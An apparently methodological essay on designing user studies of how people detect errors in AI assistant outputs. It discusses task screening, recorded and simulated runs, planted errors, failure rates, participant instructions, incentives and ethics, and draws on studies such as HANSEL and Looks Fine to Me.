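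The web-agent study in *HANSEL* shows how much an interface can affect how long checking takes. In trials that ended with a correct answer, participants took an average of 130 seconds with the new tool and 168 with the baseline. With an ordinary chat interface, correcting a small mistake can mean reopening a website and setting all the filters again. The new tool shows the page as the agent left it, so the user can change just the wrong setting.

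Nobody in that study did the tasks without the agent's answer, so the times only compare two ways of checking and leave *d* unknown. Two of the eight tasks came from AssistantBench, whose tasks require several minutes of browsing, according to Princeton University's *AssistantBench* page. Checking those two probably took less time than redoing them, but a pilot could have tested this by having a few people do the tasks unaided.

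The effort of checking also depends on the type of claim. To confirm a quoted price, a participant only has to open one page. To confirm that a flat is the cheapest in a city, they have to repeat the search, unless the interface shows how the agent sorted and filtered the results. If the new interface makes checking easier than redoing the task but the baseline doesn't, participants may check in one condition and redo the task in the other. A difference in time or accuracy is then no longer a difference between two ways of checking.

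### When easy tasks are the right choice

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* deliberately used three tasks that the agents could do. The researchers made sure beforehand that the tasks were simple and feasible, and gave participants 20 minutes for each. The study had no condition without an agent because its purpose was to find out what difficulties people have when they delegate work to an agent for the first time, not to measure whether agents improve performance.

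Easy tasks suit that question because most of the trouble people have with them can't be due to the tasks' difficulty. Participants didn't know how much detail to put in the first prompt, and some thought starting again would be quicker than asking the agent for a small edit. The researchers expect such problems to be worse in harder, less structured work.

The same tasks would be a poor test of whether an interface helps people catch errors, because everyone worked towards a different goal and the researchers had no list of the errors in each result. One participant noticed that an agent had recommended courses that did not exist, but there is no way to know how many similar errors other participants missed.

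### How a task set expires

Tasks that an assistant fails today may be useless for a study in a year. Online-Mind2Web, which supplied the other six tasks in the HANSEL study, has 300 tasks on live websites. Princeton University scored GPT-5, a model from August 2025, at 42.3%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 92.8% for that model, which was released in 2026, but *HyWe* (2026) lists the later GPT-5.5 at 74.7%.

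| Model | Source of the score | Online-Mind2Web tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Princeton University | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Lu and colleagues, working from screenshots | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Lu and colleagues, using terminal commands | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | *HyWe* | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Lu and colleagues, using terminal commands | 89.4% |

Scores for a single model differ by up to 15 points, partly because of the harness. Steel.dev also warns that different judges can give the same agent different scores. Despite this spread, the benchmark now yields far fewer failures than it once did. An agent that scores 89.4% fails only about 32 of the 300 tasks in a single run, and it would pass some of those in the next.

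AssistantBench looks harder. The best score on Princeton University's leaderboard is 38.8%, achieved by o3, a model from April 2025. The team has stopped adding new models, and the newest one listed dates from September 2025, so the leaderboard does not show whether current models still fail the tasks. Even an up-to-date score on ARCADE would be of little use in judging how a model would do on the six altered tasks in the 2024 study.

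Researchers should therefore choose one model version and use it both to screen the tasks and to run every session. A dated version available to developers is safer than a consumer app, where the model can change during the study. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT, it gave paying users only three more months with GPT-5.2 Thinking. Recruitment alone can take that long, so the retirement date is worth checking first. An older model will usually fail more often, but it is likely to be retired sooner, and its errors may no longer be typical of current models.

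The model, the harness, the assistant's built-in instructions, its settings and its tools all have to stay the same. Live websites are the hardest part to control, which is a good reason to host copies, as Yin, Guan and colleagues did.

Researchers should screen the tasks again after any change to these parts, and once more shortly before the first session. If the study runs for more than a few weeks, a few test runs each week will show whether anything has changed unnoticed. The researchers should decide in advance what to do if the assistant starts to succeed at a task, because replacing the task halfway through the study would give earlier and later participants different tests.

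Readers can judge the screening if the researchers report:

- how many candidates they started with, and why they dropped the others
- what they altered, and how often the assistant failed before and after the change
- the number of runs and successes for each task in each condition, with fresh runs listed separately
- the exact model version, harness, settings, step limit and dates
- who or what marked the outputs
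- how many trials in the study itself began with a correct output

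## Fixing the failures in advance: recorded runs, simulated assistants and planted errors

Researchers can screen for tasks that a live assistant nearly always fails, but the assistant may fail differently each time. In the anime task from the 2024 study, one participant might get the obvious error with the unsplit themes, while another gets only the subtler one with the capital letters. The sessions differ even more once participants start typing their own prompts.

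These differences would average out in a large study, but often don't in a small one. Suppose an assistant makes one of two errors on a task, each half the time, and people catch the first error in 80% of cases and the second in 20%. In the 2024 study, an average of six people did each task with each assistant. With six people, the two errors split evenly only 31% of the time. In 22% of cases, one error appears at least five times, which moves the expected catch rate from 50% to either at least 70% or at most 30%. An interface can therefore look good or bad because of which errors it happened to get.

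Researchers can avoid this by deciding before the first session what the assistant will get wrong.

### Four ways to fix a failure

The methods below run roughly from least to most control over the error.

The simplest method is to use a recorded run. Researchers run the assistant until it fails in a useful way, store the run and show it to every participant. For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave Code Interpreter, OpenAI's data-analysis tool, queries from ARCADE, the benchmark behind the tasks of the 2024 study. They picked responses that covered a range of errors, and twenty-two professional analysts each reviewed some of them, with the code and explanations exactly as the tool had written them. With a stored run, the assistant can't unexpectedly get the task right during a session, and researchers can keep using the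 run after the model is retired. They also need only one useful failure per task, rather than a new one for each participant. But they can't choose which errors the assistant makes, and the type they most want to study may never occur.

A simulated assistant looks like a working system but follows a script. It can display progress, ask a question halfway and return a prepared answer, so researchers can choose the step at which the error occurs. If a participant makes a request the script doesn't cover, the reply will be vague or irrelevant, and the participant may realise that there is no assistant. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden researcher writes or selects the replies. The researcher can handle unexpected requests but has to answer about as fast as software would and treat all participants alike, including those using the interface the team hopes will do best. A cheaper option now is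 to let a language model handle the conversation and script only the reply that contains the error.

Researchers can also edit a real output by hand. Adding an error to a correct output gives them two versions that differ only in that error, and they can show each version to half the participants. Recorded failures rarely come in such pairs. However, edits can leave traces, such as a total that no longer matches the rows above it. The original may also have errors of its own. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, but could not count false alarms because the papers already had problems, so a complaint about something else might well have been correct.

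Finally, researchers can instruct a model to make a particular kind of mistake and write the whole output around that mistake. The model keeps the style uniform and carries the error through everything that follows, which is tedious to do by hand. But it may also leave the mistake out, make it too obvious or add others, so someone has to read every output before participants see it.

### Steering when nothing runs live

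Participants cannot steer a run that has already ended. Whether this matters depends on the research question. Gu and colleagues ruled out follow-up prompts because they wanted to watch people check an answer, and skill at writing prompts would have affected the results. They accepted that this restricted analysts. To make the restriction believable, they told participants that an intern had written the prompt and was unsure whether the answer was right. They also asked several expert data scientists to confirm that the data tables supplied with each answer were enough to judge it.

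Recorded runs suit comparisons of interfaces that display the same work differently, but not comparisons of assistants that work in different ways. Stepwise, from the 2024 study, stops for approval at every step, while the chat baseline writes all its code at once, so the same recording could not be used for both.

Some studies start from a fixed failure and then let participants steer the AI live, which restores some of the control that a recording removes. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, gave each of eight participants a recorded failure by a team of five AI agents, along with a list of errors that earlier participants had found in it. The eight could rewind the run to any message, edit the message and let the agents continue from there. Everyone working on a task therefore began with the same failure, but the runs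 diverged after the first edit. Two of the eight got the agents to the right answer within 30 minutes. A model can respond differently each time to the same input, and participants were often unsure whether an edit had made any difference.

Another solution is to let participants repair the result without the assistant. The HANSEL study did this by combining recorded answers with live web pages.

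### HANSEL: eight recorded runs

The study of HANSEL, the tool that displays the web pages behind an agent's answer, used eight stored runs, so the developers did not have to run an agent for it. They chose the eight from 96 runs in the logs of Princeton University's agent leaderboard, all of them on tasks with a single checkable answer. The agent was right in four of the eight and wrong in the other four, and all four errors were natural failures.

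There were two tasks of each type, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered. Participants switched interfaces after every task, so everyone did one task of each type with each interface.

| Type of task | Tasks | Agent's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing calculation | 1 and 4 | Right |
| Sorting and filtering | 2 and 7 | Wrong |
| Selection under constraints | 3 and 6 | Wrong |
| Information retrieval | 5 and 8 | Right |

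The last column follows from the errors that *HANSEL* describes, such as choosing a product that was not the cheapest. Each participant therefore saw two right and two wrong answers in each interface, which makes the comparison between interfaces fair. However, the agent was always right on two types of task and always wrong on the other two. If people did worse when the agent was wrong, the reason could be that sorting and selection tasks are harder. Showing half the participants a correct run of a task and the other half a failed run of the same task would separate the effect of the agent's errors from the effect of task difficulty.

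The 14 participants were people from a large research university, half of them in computing or engineering, and eight had never used an AI agent. They submitted a correct answer in 82.1% of trials with HANSEL and 75.0% with the chat baseline. The percentages correspond to these numbers of trials:

| | Baseline | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89.3%) | 27 of 28 (96.4%) |
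| Correct answers when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
| All trials | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |

The interfaces differ by only four trials, which is not statistically significant (p = .29). Someone who accepted every answer unread would have scored 50%, so people clearly checked the answers with both interfaces. The split by the agent's correctness is still worth reporting, because an interface that only made people more suspicious would raise scores when the agent was wrong (second row) and lower them when it was right (first row). HANSEL scored slightly higher in both rows.

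HANSEL's advantage in speed was clearer, at 130 seconds against 168 in the 88 trials that ended with a correct answer (p < .001). Counting only correct trials can mislead, because it leaves out trials in which people quickly accepted a wrong answer. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on all 112 trials and found almost the same difference.

Screen recordings help explain the time saved with HANSEL. In 10 of the 42 correct baseline trials, participants went straight to a browser and redid the task without using the agent's answer. Nobody did this with HANSEL, and in half of the correct HANSEL trials participants never left the interface. Some of the time saved therefore came from participants checking the agent's answer instead of redoing the task.

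Participants were also more confident with HANSEL (6.05 versus 4.82 on a seven-point scale), although they were not significantly more accurate. Some checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether it had taken them correctly. A clear display of the agent's steps may make a wrong answer more convincing.

The live pages let people repair errors, but they also bring back some of the variation that a recording removes. Prices and listings change, so an answer that was wrong when the agent gave it may later be right. Researchers who use live pages therefore have to recheck the correct answers before each session.

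### Plans with a bad step

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to make errors. Their 214 online participants reviewed AI output for five writing tasks. The output for each task was a plan and a draft based on it. The researchers tested whether questions about the plan would make people review more critically. One group had to identify assumptions behind a step of the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a control group got no questions.

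GPT-4o wrote the plans and drafts before the study, and the researchers inspected them by hand. For three of the five tasks, they had told the model to include a wrong step, a missing step, or several irrelevant steps in the plan. The draft followed the plan, so the error appeared in both. All participants saw the same text.

One task was to summarise user reviews of a productivity app for its design team. Many reviewers complained about unreliable syncing and vanishing reminders. The planted step was an instruction for the AI to emphasise what users commonly praised, and the resulting draft described "a largely positive user experience", backed by genuine quotations. Nothing in the draft itself looked wrong, so participants had to compare it with the reviews, which were on the same screen, to notice the problem.

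Participants gave written feedback, and the researchers marked whether it identified the planted error. People were less accurate on the three tasks with errors than on the two without. Participants who were asked about assumptions accepted flawed output least often, and those who were asked what-if questions accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was significant (p = .008 after correction for multiple comparisons). Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment does not show that either kind of question is better than none.

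Even the ranking of the groups is uncertain. In a second analysis, which adjusts for the task and for differences between participants, the assumptions group was the least accurate, at 33%, and the what-if group the most accurate, at 58%. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent, but they rank these two groups in opposite orders.

The study counted participants who criticised an error-free draft as having wrongly rejected it, yet almost any draft can be improved. This problem is hard to avoid with writing tasks. Whether a step in a plan is irrelevant is also partly a matter of taste. Because nothing ran live, participants never saw a revised draft, so the study measured whether they could describe a problem but not whether they could get the AI to fix it.

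### Silent and visible failures in code

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in code and varied whether they caused visible failures. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's first version was correct for two functions, had a silent defect for two, and failed visibly for two.

Each task came with automatic checks that the code had to pass before participants could move on. The checks caught the visible failures but not the silent defects, and a comment next to the failed checks explained what was wrong. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. The study fixed the agent's first output in advance, but participants could still steer the agent by asking for changes, and they could read, run and edit the code themselves.

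Participants readily identified the visible failures, unsurprisingly, since a message names the problem and the task can't continue until it is solved. Researchers can learn little about verification from such trials, but can use them as a control. Someone who repairs visible failures but misses silent ones can evidently fix code, so their difficulty is with checking.

Participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the defect:

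| Task | Silent defect | What reveals it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | One class starting exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Find each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | Readings in the wrong order | 4 of 12 |
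| Build a queue from waiting-list requests | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | The same tag in mixed letter case | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

This spread did not show up in the pilot, which is unsurprising because six participants who each met two of the six defects provided only two observations per defect. The spread also means that the 39% reflects the choice of defects as much as it reflects people. If the first defect had been as easy as the last, the overall rate would have been 51%.

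Nearly everyone went beyond the required checks, but often in ways that could not reveal the bug. In 23 of the 71 cases, participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases, the participant investigated a specific risk and produced evidence of the defect. In five of those, the participant did not recognise what the evidence meant, and in four, the participant recognised the defect but could not fix it. The other 26 ended in a repair, as did two cases without a targeted test.

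Participants' confidence did not predict their success. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Visible failures can also affect how people check later tasks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people had the second sequence, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Participants also fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first half of the session and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. A researcher who mixes silent and visible failures should therefore vary their order across participants.

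### How to write a seeded failure

Suppose researchers want to know whether people notice that an assistant has counted the wrong thing. The assistant receives an online shop's orders and has to report how many different products customers returned in November, and what share of the shop's 40 products that is. There were three returns: one kettle, four lamps and two more kettles. The right answer is two products, or 5%.

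1. **Choose a type of error that occurs in real runs.** In one of the runs that Gu and colleagues recorded, the assistant counted the units returned instead of the distinct products. Here, the same mistake gives seven.

2. **Place it.** The researchers decide which step goes wrong. An error in an early step affects more of the output and gives participants more chances to notice it. In this example it belongs in the line of code that counts the returns.

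3. **Make every later step consistent with it.** Seven out of 40 is 17.5%. If the report still gives 5%, participants can spot the contradiction without looking at the data. The explanation, any chart and any recommendation have to follow from the wrong number too, and the code has to produce it when someone runs it.

4. **Keep one defensible right answer.** "How many items were returned?" could refer to units or products, and a participant who accepted seven would have a point. The phrase "different products" rules that out. The prompt in the recorded run had this very ambiguity, so the analysts also received a fuller description of what the question was meant to find out.

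5. **Confirm that people can reach the evidence.** Participants need to be able to open the list of orders and see the kettle twice. The researchers should try this in every condition. If the baseline hides the list, the study compares access to the data as well as two ways of displaying it. It helps to write down what would expose each error, as Dissanayake and colleagues did for their defects.

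6. **Have someone outside the team try it.** The tester does the task without hints, then learns what the error was. If the tester defends the assistant's answer, the brief is still ambiguous. If the tester finds a different error, the researchers have planted more than they intended.

Planting several errors of different kinds is safest, because the pilot for the coding study did not predict well which defects people would miss.

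### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Litvak points out that individual planted errors may be unlike those that occur naturally, or they may be realistic but occur in the wrong proportions. Litvak did not know how the 100 planted errors compared with those in real papers in either respect.

Some evidence suggests that individual planted errors can be realistic. When Gu and colleagues asked Code Interpreter for the five top-rated Nivea products, its unedited answer left out the "Nivea Men" range. Kazemitabaar and colleagues list nearly the same mistake among the issues in their altered tasks. Ghosh and colleagues based their error types on weaknesses that earlier research had found in language models, although they knew of no complete classification of errors in plans.

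Planted bugs can also be hard to fix. The defect that merged back-to-back classes came from writing "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Software testers use tools to make such changes automatically, creating faulty copies of a program, known as mutants, to check whether their tests detect them. This change looks artificial, but only one participant in 12 fixed it.

Natural failures are messier than planted ones. Epperson and colleagues' participants identified four main errors in one failed run and three in another, whereas researchers usually plant one per task. Natural runs also contain a lot of wasted effort. In the 96 runs behind the HANSEL study, only about a quarter of the agent's steps mattered for tracing its answer. The rest were navigation, abandoned searches and failed attempts. Any of these might make an observer suspicious, but they are missing when researchers edit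 an error into a successful run.

The errors that researchers think of first may also be too obvious. AI reviewers found Litvak's first set so easily that it was useless as a test. To make it harder, Litvak had to delete information from the papers as well as insert mistakes, and the seven errors that no system found were all deletions. The reviewers were AI systems, so this does not establish which errors people find difficult. Still, an omission leaves no wrong text for a human reader to notice, so a set of planted errors should probably include some omissions.

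How much the differences between planted and natural errors matter depends on what the study is for. They are a serious problem for estimating how often people miss errors in daily work. The 39% from the coding study is not such an estimate, and Dissanayake and colleagues recommend studying natural failures in larger codebases. For comparing two interfaces, planted errors are adequate if changing the interface affects how often people find them as much as it would for natural errors. A new interface that highlights places where the agent got stuck and tried again, for example, would not meet this condition, because it could help people find many natural errors but not one planted in a smooth run.

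Researchers should therefore record natural failures when they can find suitable ones, and plant errors mainly to cover types that did not turn up. Including both in one study also provides a rough test of the planted errors. If participants catch most of the planted errors and few of the natural ones, the planted errors were too easy. Smaller gaps mean little, because catch rates can vary widely even among errors from the same team, as they did for the six silent defects.

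## How often the assistant should fail, and what to tell participants

After deciding what the assistant will get wrong, researchers have to decide how often. If every output contains an error, participants learn to search for one. They can also get a perfect catch rate (the share of wrong outputs they recognise as wrong) by rejecting everything unread. If errors are as rare as in everyday use, participants behave more naturally, but each sees too few errors for researchers to analyse.

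Imagine 20 participants who do 10 trials each:

| Failure rate | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Margin of error for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 180 | ±22 points |
| 30% | 60 | 140 | ±13 points |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | ±10 points |
| 100% | 200 | 0 | ±7 points |

These are 95% margins of error for a catch rate of 50%, assuming all trials are independent. One person's trials tend to have similar results, so the true margins are usually wider.

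In a study where 20 participants each check ten outputs, split between two interfaces, a 10% failure rate gives each participant only one wrong output. Each interface then has ten wrong outputs, seen by different people, so the researchers can't compare how often the same person catches errors in each interface, which is the main benefit of a within-subjects design. They would need 100 participants to get the 100 wrong outputs that 20 participants provide at a 50% failure rate.

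### The rates that studies have chosen

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested when an AI agent should pause and ask its user to confirm the work so far. Its 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. They did each kind of task twice, once confirming the work only at the end and once confirming it at checkpoints selected with a mathematical model to save time. All six trials contained an error. The researchers added a seventh, error-free trial so that participants would not expect an error every time.

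The table compares this study with three from earlier sections, including the plan-review experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that participants reject as wrong.

| Study | Trials with an error | Correct outputs per participant | What the researchers can measure |
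|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues (data analysis) | 6 of 6 | 0 | Errors found and repaired, but no false alarms |
| *When Should Users Check?* (confirmation timing) | 6 of 7 | 1 | Time to find and fix errors; false alarms only roughly |
| Ghosh and colleagues (plan review) | 3 of 5 | 2, including a warm-up | Catch rate; false alarm rate on very few tasks |
| *HANSEL* (answers from the web) | 4 of 8 | 4 | Catch rate and false alarm rate about equally well |

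The failure rate also affects results that have nothing to do with false alarms. In the confirmation study, checkpoints cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, and every trial in that comparison contained an error. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, but cost slightly more time than they saved when it came late. Suppose they also cost 12 seconds in a run without errors. If only one run in ten went wrong, the average effect would be 0.1 × 36 − 0.9 × 12, or a loss of about 7 seconds. (The model would schedule fewer checkpoints for a more reliable agent, which should reduce the loss.)

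In the plan-review experiment, the AI's draft was error-free in two tasks. One was a deliberately simple warm-up with a 45-word library notice, and the other was a 651-word essay. The false alarm rate for realistic work therefore depends on how people reacted to a single essay.

An error rate of one half avoids most of these problems, and anyone who accepts everything or rejects everything gets only half the judgements right. But if everyone sees exactly four errors in eight, a participant who guesses this can count errors to work out how many are left. Researchers can prevent that by giving some people three errors and others five, with the same average in every condition.

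### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and know it from visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in airport luggage or abnormalities in medical scans. People who rarely find anything become more inclined to answer that nothing is there, so their miss rate rises and their false alarm rate falls. The opposite happens when targets are common.

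Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied how the share of cancerous cells affects people who label images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. They first reanalysed two earlier experiments with students. In one, the share was 25%, 50% or 75%, and as it rose, students missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms. In the other, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when the share was 10%, and called more than half of the healthy cells cancerous when it was 90%.

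Knowing the share of cancerous cells before each block of images did not prevent the effect. A majority vote among seven students did even worse than individuals, missing more cancerous cells when the share was 10% and raising more false alarms when it was 90%, because most students were wrong in the same direction. Recruiting more participants therefore makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove the effect.

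Epping and colleagues then ran an experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app. A third of the images were test items, and users learned the right answer after labelling each one. They got no feedback on the other images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the test items were cancerous too, users missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. When half of the test items were cancerous, misses fell and false alarms rose, which brought the two rates much closer together. That change also raised the overall share of cancerous cells from 20% to 30%, so feedback may not fully explain the result.

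Practice trials could influence a user study in the same way. If the assistant fails in every practice trial and the experimenter points out each error, participants will begin the real trials expecting more errors. It is safer to give the practice trials about the same failure rate as the real ones.

Part of the prevalence effect is a reasonable response to the odds. Suppose accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a correct one. If half the outputs are wrong, a person should reject one when the evidence points even slightly towards an error. If only 10% are wrong, they should reject one only when the evidence is more than nine times as likely to occur with a wrong output as with a correct one.

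A study with many errors will therefore probably overestimate how many errors people would catch at work. The size of the overestimate is uncertain, because people can judge a cell at a glance, whereas they have to decide to check a data analysis and then spend minutes doing it.

A comparison between interfaces can still be valid if frequent errors raise the catch rate equally in both. An equal increase is doubtful when one interface reminds people to check and the other doesn't. Frequent errors keep people alert even without reminders, so the study may miss a benefit that reminders would have in daily use.

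### How errors affect later use

Errors that people have already seen also influence whether they want to use the assistant again. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten demonstrations of a tool that draws diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed in one, three or five of the demonstrations, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

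Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn $0.50 for each one it got right. The computer drew a random price, and only participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth.

The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more, but the difference was small and not significant ($0.23 against $0.25).

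Bids fell by only 6 cents, less than the demonstrations seem to justify. A $0.50 prize is worth $0.45 on average with a tool that works 90% of the time and $0.25 with one that works half the time, a difference of 20 cents. This comparison is rough because success also depended on the participant's own prompt.

Anthis and colleagues measured willingness to use a tool, not how carefully people check its output. Their participants also saw which demonstrations had failed, whereas people in a verification study know only about the errors they notice. An interface that helps people notice more errors can therefore make the assistant seem less reliable, even if its outputs are equally good in both conditions, and participants may carry that distrust into the next condition. Asking them after each condition what share of the outputs they think was wrong would help detect this.

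For a small comparison of interfaces, a failure rate between 30% and 50% is usually a good compromise. It provides enough wrong outputs to compare the interfaces and enough correct ones to show whether participants distrust everything the assistant produces. A rate of 100% is better for studying how people repair errors, because every trial contains one. Studies of behaviour at realistic failure rates need far more people, each doing a few trials, and are easiest to run online.

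### What to say about the errors

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, chose a failure rate of 25% for their study of oversight, which here means people judging the answers of an AI that may know more than they do. Earlier experiments had often made the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time. This gives researchers equal numbers of right and wrong answers to analyse, but it can't show whether people defer too much to a system they know is usually right. Recchia and colleagues therefore told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

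In their first study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and an invented language, and could consult a chatbot. The researchers had asked the model every question beforehand and gave each participant three that it had answered correctly and one that it had not. After chatting with the model, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have reached by copying its original answers.

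However, the model did not always repeat its mistakes. In 72 cases, a participant answered correctly although the model had been wrong beforehand, but in 20 of these the model supported the right answer during the chat. The true failure rate was therefore below 25%, and some participants who seemed to have caught an error did not need to catch one to answer correctly.

The second study used fixed written answers, again with 75% correct. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of the freelancers also got AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Participants averaged 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer. The online research made them more confident in the AI's wrong answers, which Recchia and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias, the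 tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Everyone had heard the same description of the model, so the study can't show how much that description contributed.

Researchers can also tell participants only that the assistant sometimes makes mistakes, but this probably changes behaviour very little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle AI errors, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one reviewed study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not affect whether medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising. Instructions should therefore not include examples that resemble the errors in the tasks, unless the study is testing such guidance.

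Telling participants the exact failure rate gives them all the same expectation, but it can lead them to count errors and stop checking once they have found as many as they expect. Participants who are told nothing about failures rely on their own expectations, which can differ greatly. In *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 15 people built predictive models with an AI agent. One said, "I am very confident that AI can do everything right," while another planned to "read every detail" because "AI will hallucinate".

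The researchers judged that three participants largely trusted the agent, eight checked its work selectively and four examined it closely. Each participant used one of three interfaces, and none of the five who saw only the agent's raw logs examined its work closely. The logs may have discouraged careful checking, or the careful people may have ended up in the other groups by chance.

For most comparisons, it is enough to give all participants the same short, truthful statement that some outputs may be wrong, without saying how many.

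### Making checking the participant's job

Kazemitabaar and colleagues told participants that they were responsible for finding the AI's mistakes. In the *HANSEL* study, a researcher watched while participants tried to submit correct answers, and HANSEL's developers acknowledge that people may have checked more than they would in everyday use. Chen and colleagues instead asked participants to produce a working model and let them decide how much to check.

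If participants are told to check the AI's work, the study measures whether they can find errors once they look. If they are told to complete a task, it also measures whether they look at all. This is closer to ordinary use because, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, people who consult an AI are usually trying to get something done, not to judge its accuracy. An interface that helps mainly by reminding people to check may seem useless if the instructions have already reminded them.

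Paying for accuracy can also encourage checking, but the size of the incentive depends on the failure rate. Suppose participants earn $1 for each correct final result. If one of ten outputs is wrong, they earn only $1 more by checking perfectly than by accepting everything, compared with $5 more if five are wrong.

Evidence from Recchia and colleagues suggests that money doesn't reliably make people better at checking. In their first study, half the participants knew they could earn an extra £6, which made no significant difference to their accuracy. This was a weak test, because the bonus depended on whether the same chatbot would answer similar questions better by imitating the participant's questioning, and nobody earned it.

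In the later part of the second study, participants were offered $15 for each correct answer, and they still became more confident in wrong answers after doing research. Among those without the AI's suggestions, average accuracy was 74% both before and after the researchers introduced the bonus. The researchers also changed the instructions when they introduced it, so this comparison can't isolate its effect.

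A bonus can also reward the wrong behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues told participants they could earn a bonus for high-quality feedback on the AI's plans and drafts. This probably encouraged effort, but it may also have encouraged people to find fault with sound drafts. Paying for correct acceptances as well as caught errors reduces that temptation.

### Hiding which system is the researchers' own

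Participants often try to produce the result that researchers seem to want. Psychologists call the cues that reveal the desired result demand characteristics. To weaken these cues, Chen and colleagues told participants only that they were comparing interfaces for an AI data-science system, not which interface they had built. They also didn't say whether each participant was using the weaker or the stronger of two models.

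This matters most for ratings. Participants completed 90% of tasks successfully with both MUSE, the researchers' interface, and the better of its two baselines, and their times did not differ significantly. But people who used MUSE gave much higher ratings for how far the system helped them trust its outputs (p < .001). The difference may be genuine, since MUSE offers help with verification that the baseline lacks. Politeness may also have raised the ratings, because it can influence a rating far more easily than it can help a participant find an error.

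Each participant in that study saw only one interface, which made it harder to guess which was new. In a within-subjects design, people see both and will often guess correctly, especially if one looks polished and the other consists of plain logs. Neutral names, similar visual design and a script for the experimenter all make guessing harder. Researchers can also ask participants at the end which system they thought was new, then check whether those who guessed correctly rated it more highly.

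### Deception, consent and debriefing

Researchers who study verification can't tell participants which outputs are wrong. Withholding that information is different from telling participants something false, such as that a recorded run is live, a hidden researcher is a computer, or an assistant that fails half the time is usually right. Researchers need a stronger justification for false statements, and they have to tell the ethics board about them.

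Researchers can often avoid telling participants anything false by wording the instructions carefully. For example, "You will review work prepared with an AI assistant, and some of it may contain mistakes" is true even if the researchers inserted the mistakes by hand. They can also state in the consent form that they will explain some details of the study only at the end.

An ethics board exempted the study of *HANSEL* from full review as a benign behavioural intervention with adults. Under US federal rules, a study that deceives participants about its nature or purpose qualifies for this exemption only if they agree in advance to being unaware or misled. A study with a cover story may therefore not qualify, even if a similar study did.

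Anthis and colleagues obtained ethics approval and consent beforehand and debriefed participants afterwards. Participants saw the results of their own prompts only at the end, so that the results could not influence later bids.

Before revealing anything in the debriefing, researchers should ask participants what they thought the study was about, how many outputs they believed were wrong, and whether they suspected that someone had planted the errors. Answers given after participants learn the truth are of little use.

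The debriefing should identify every wrong output, give the correct answer and say which errors the researchers planted. Saying only that some outputs were wrong isn't enough, because someone who missed an error may still believe it, which could do harm if it concerned medicine or law. The debriefing should also explain that the researchers chose the failure rate, so that participants don't judge the real product by it. If the participants all come from one university or company, the researchers can ask them not to discuss the tasks with colleagues, or send the full explanation after the last session.

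## Choosing the comparison and assigning systems and tasks

Once researchers know which errors participants will encounter and how often, they have to choose a baseline and decide who does which task with which system. Poor choices can produce a difference between systems that is unrelated to how well they help people check the AI's work.

### A fair baseline

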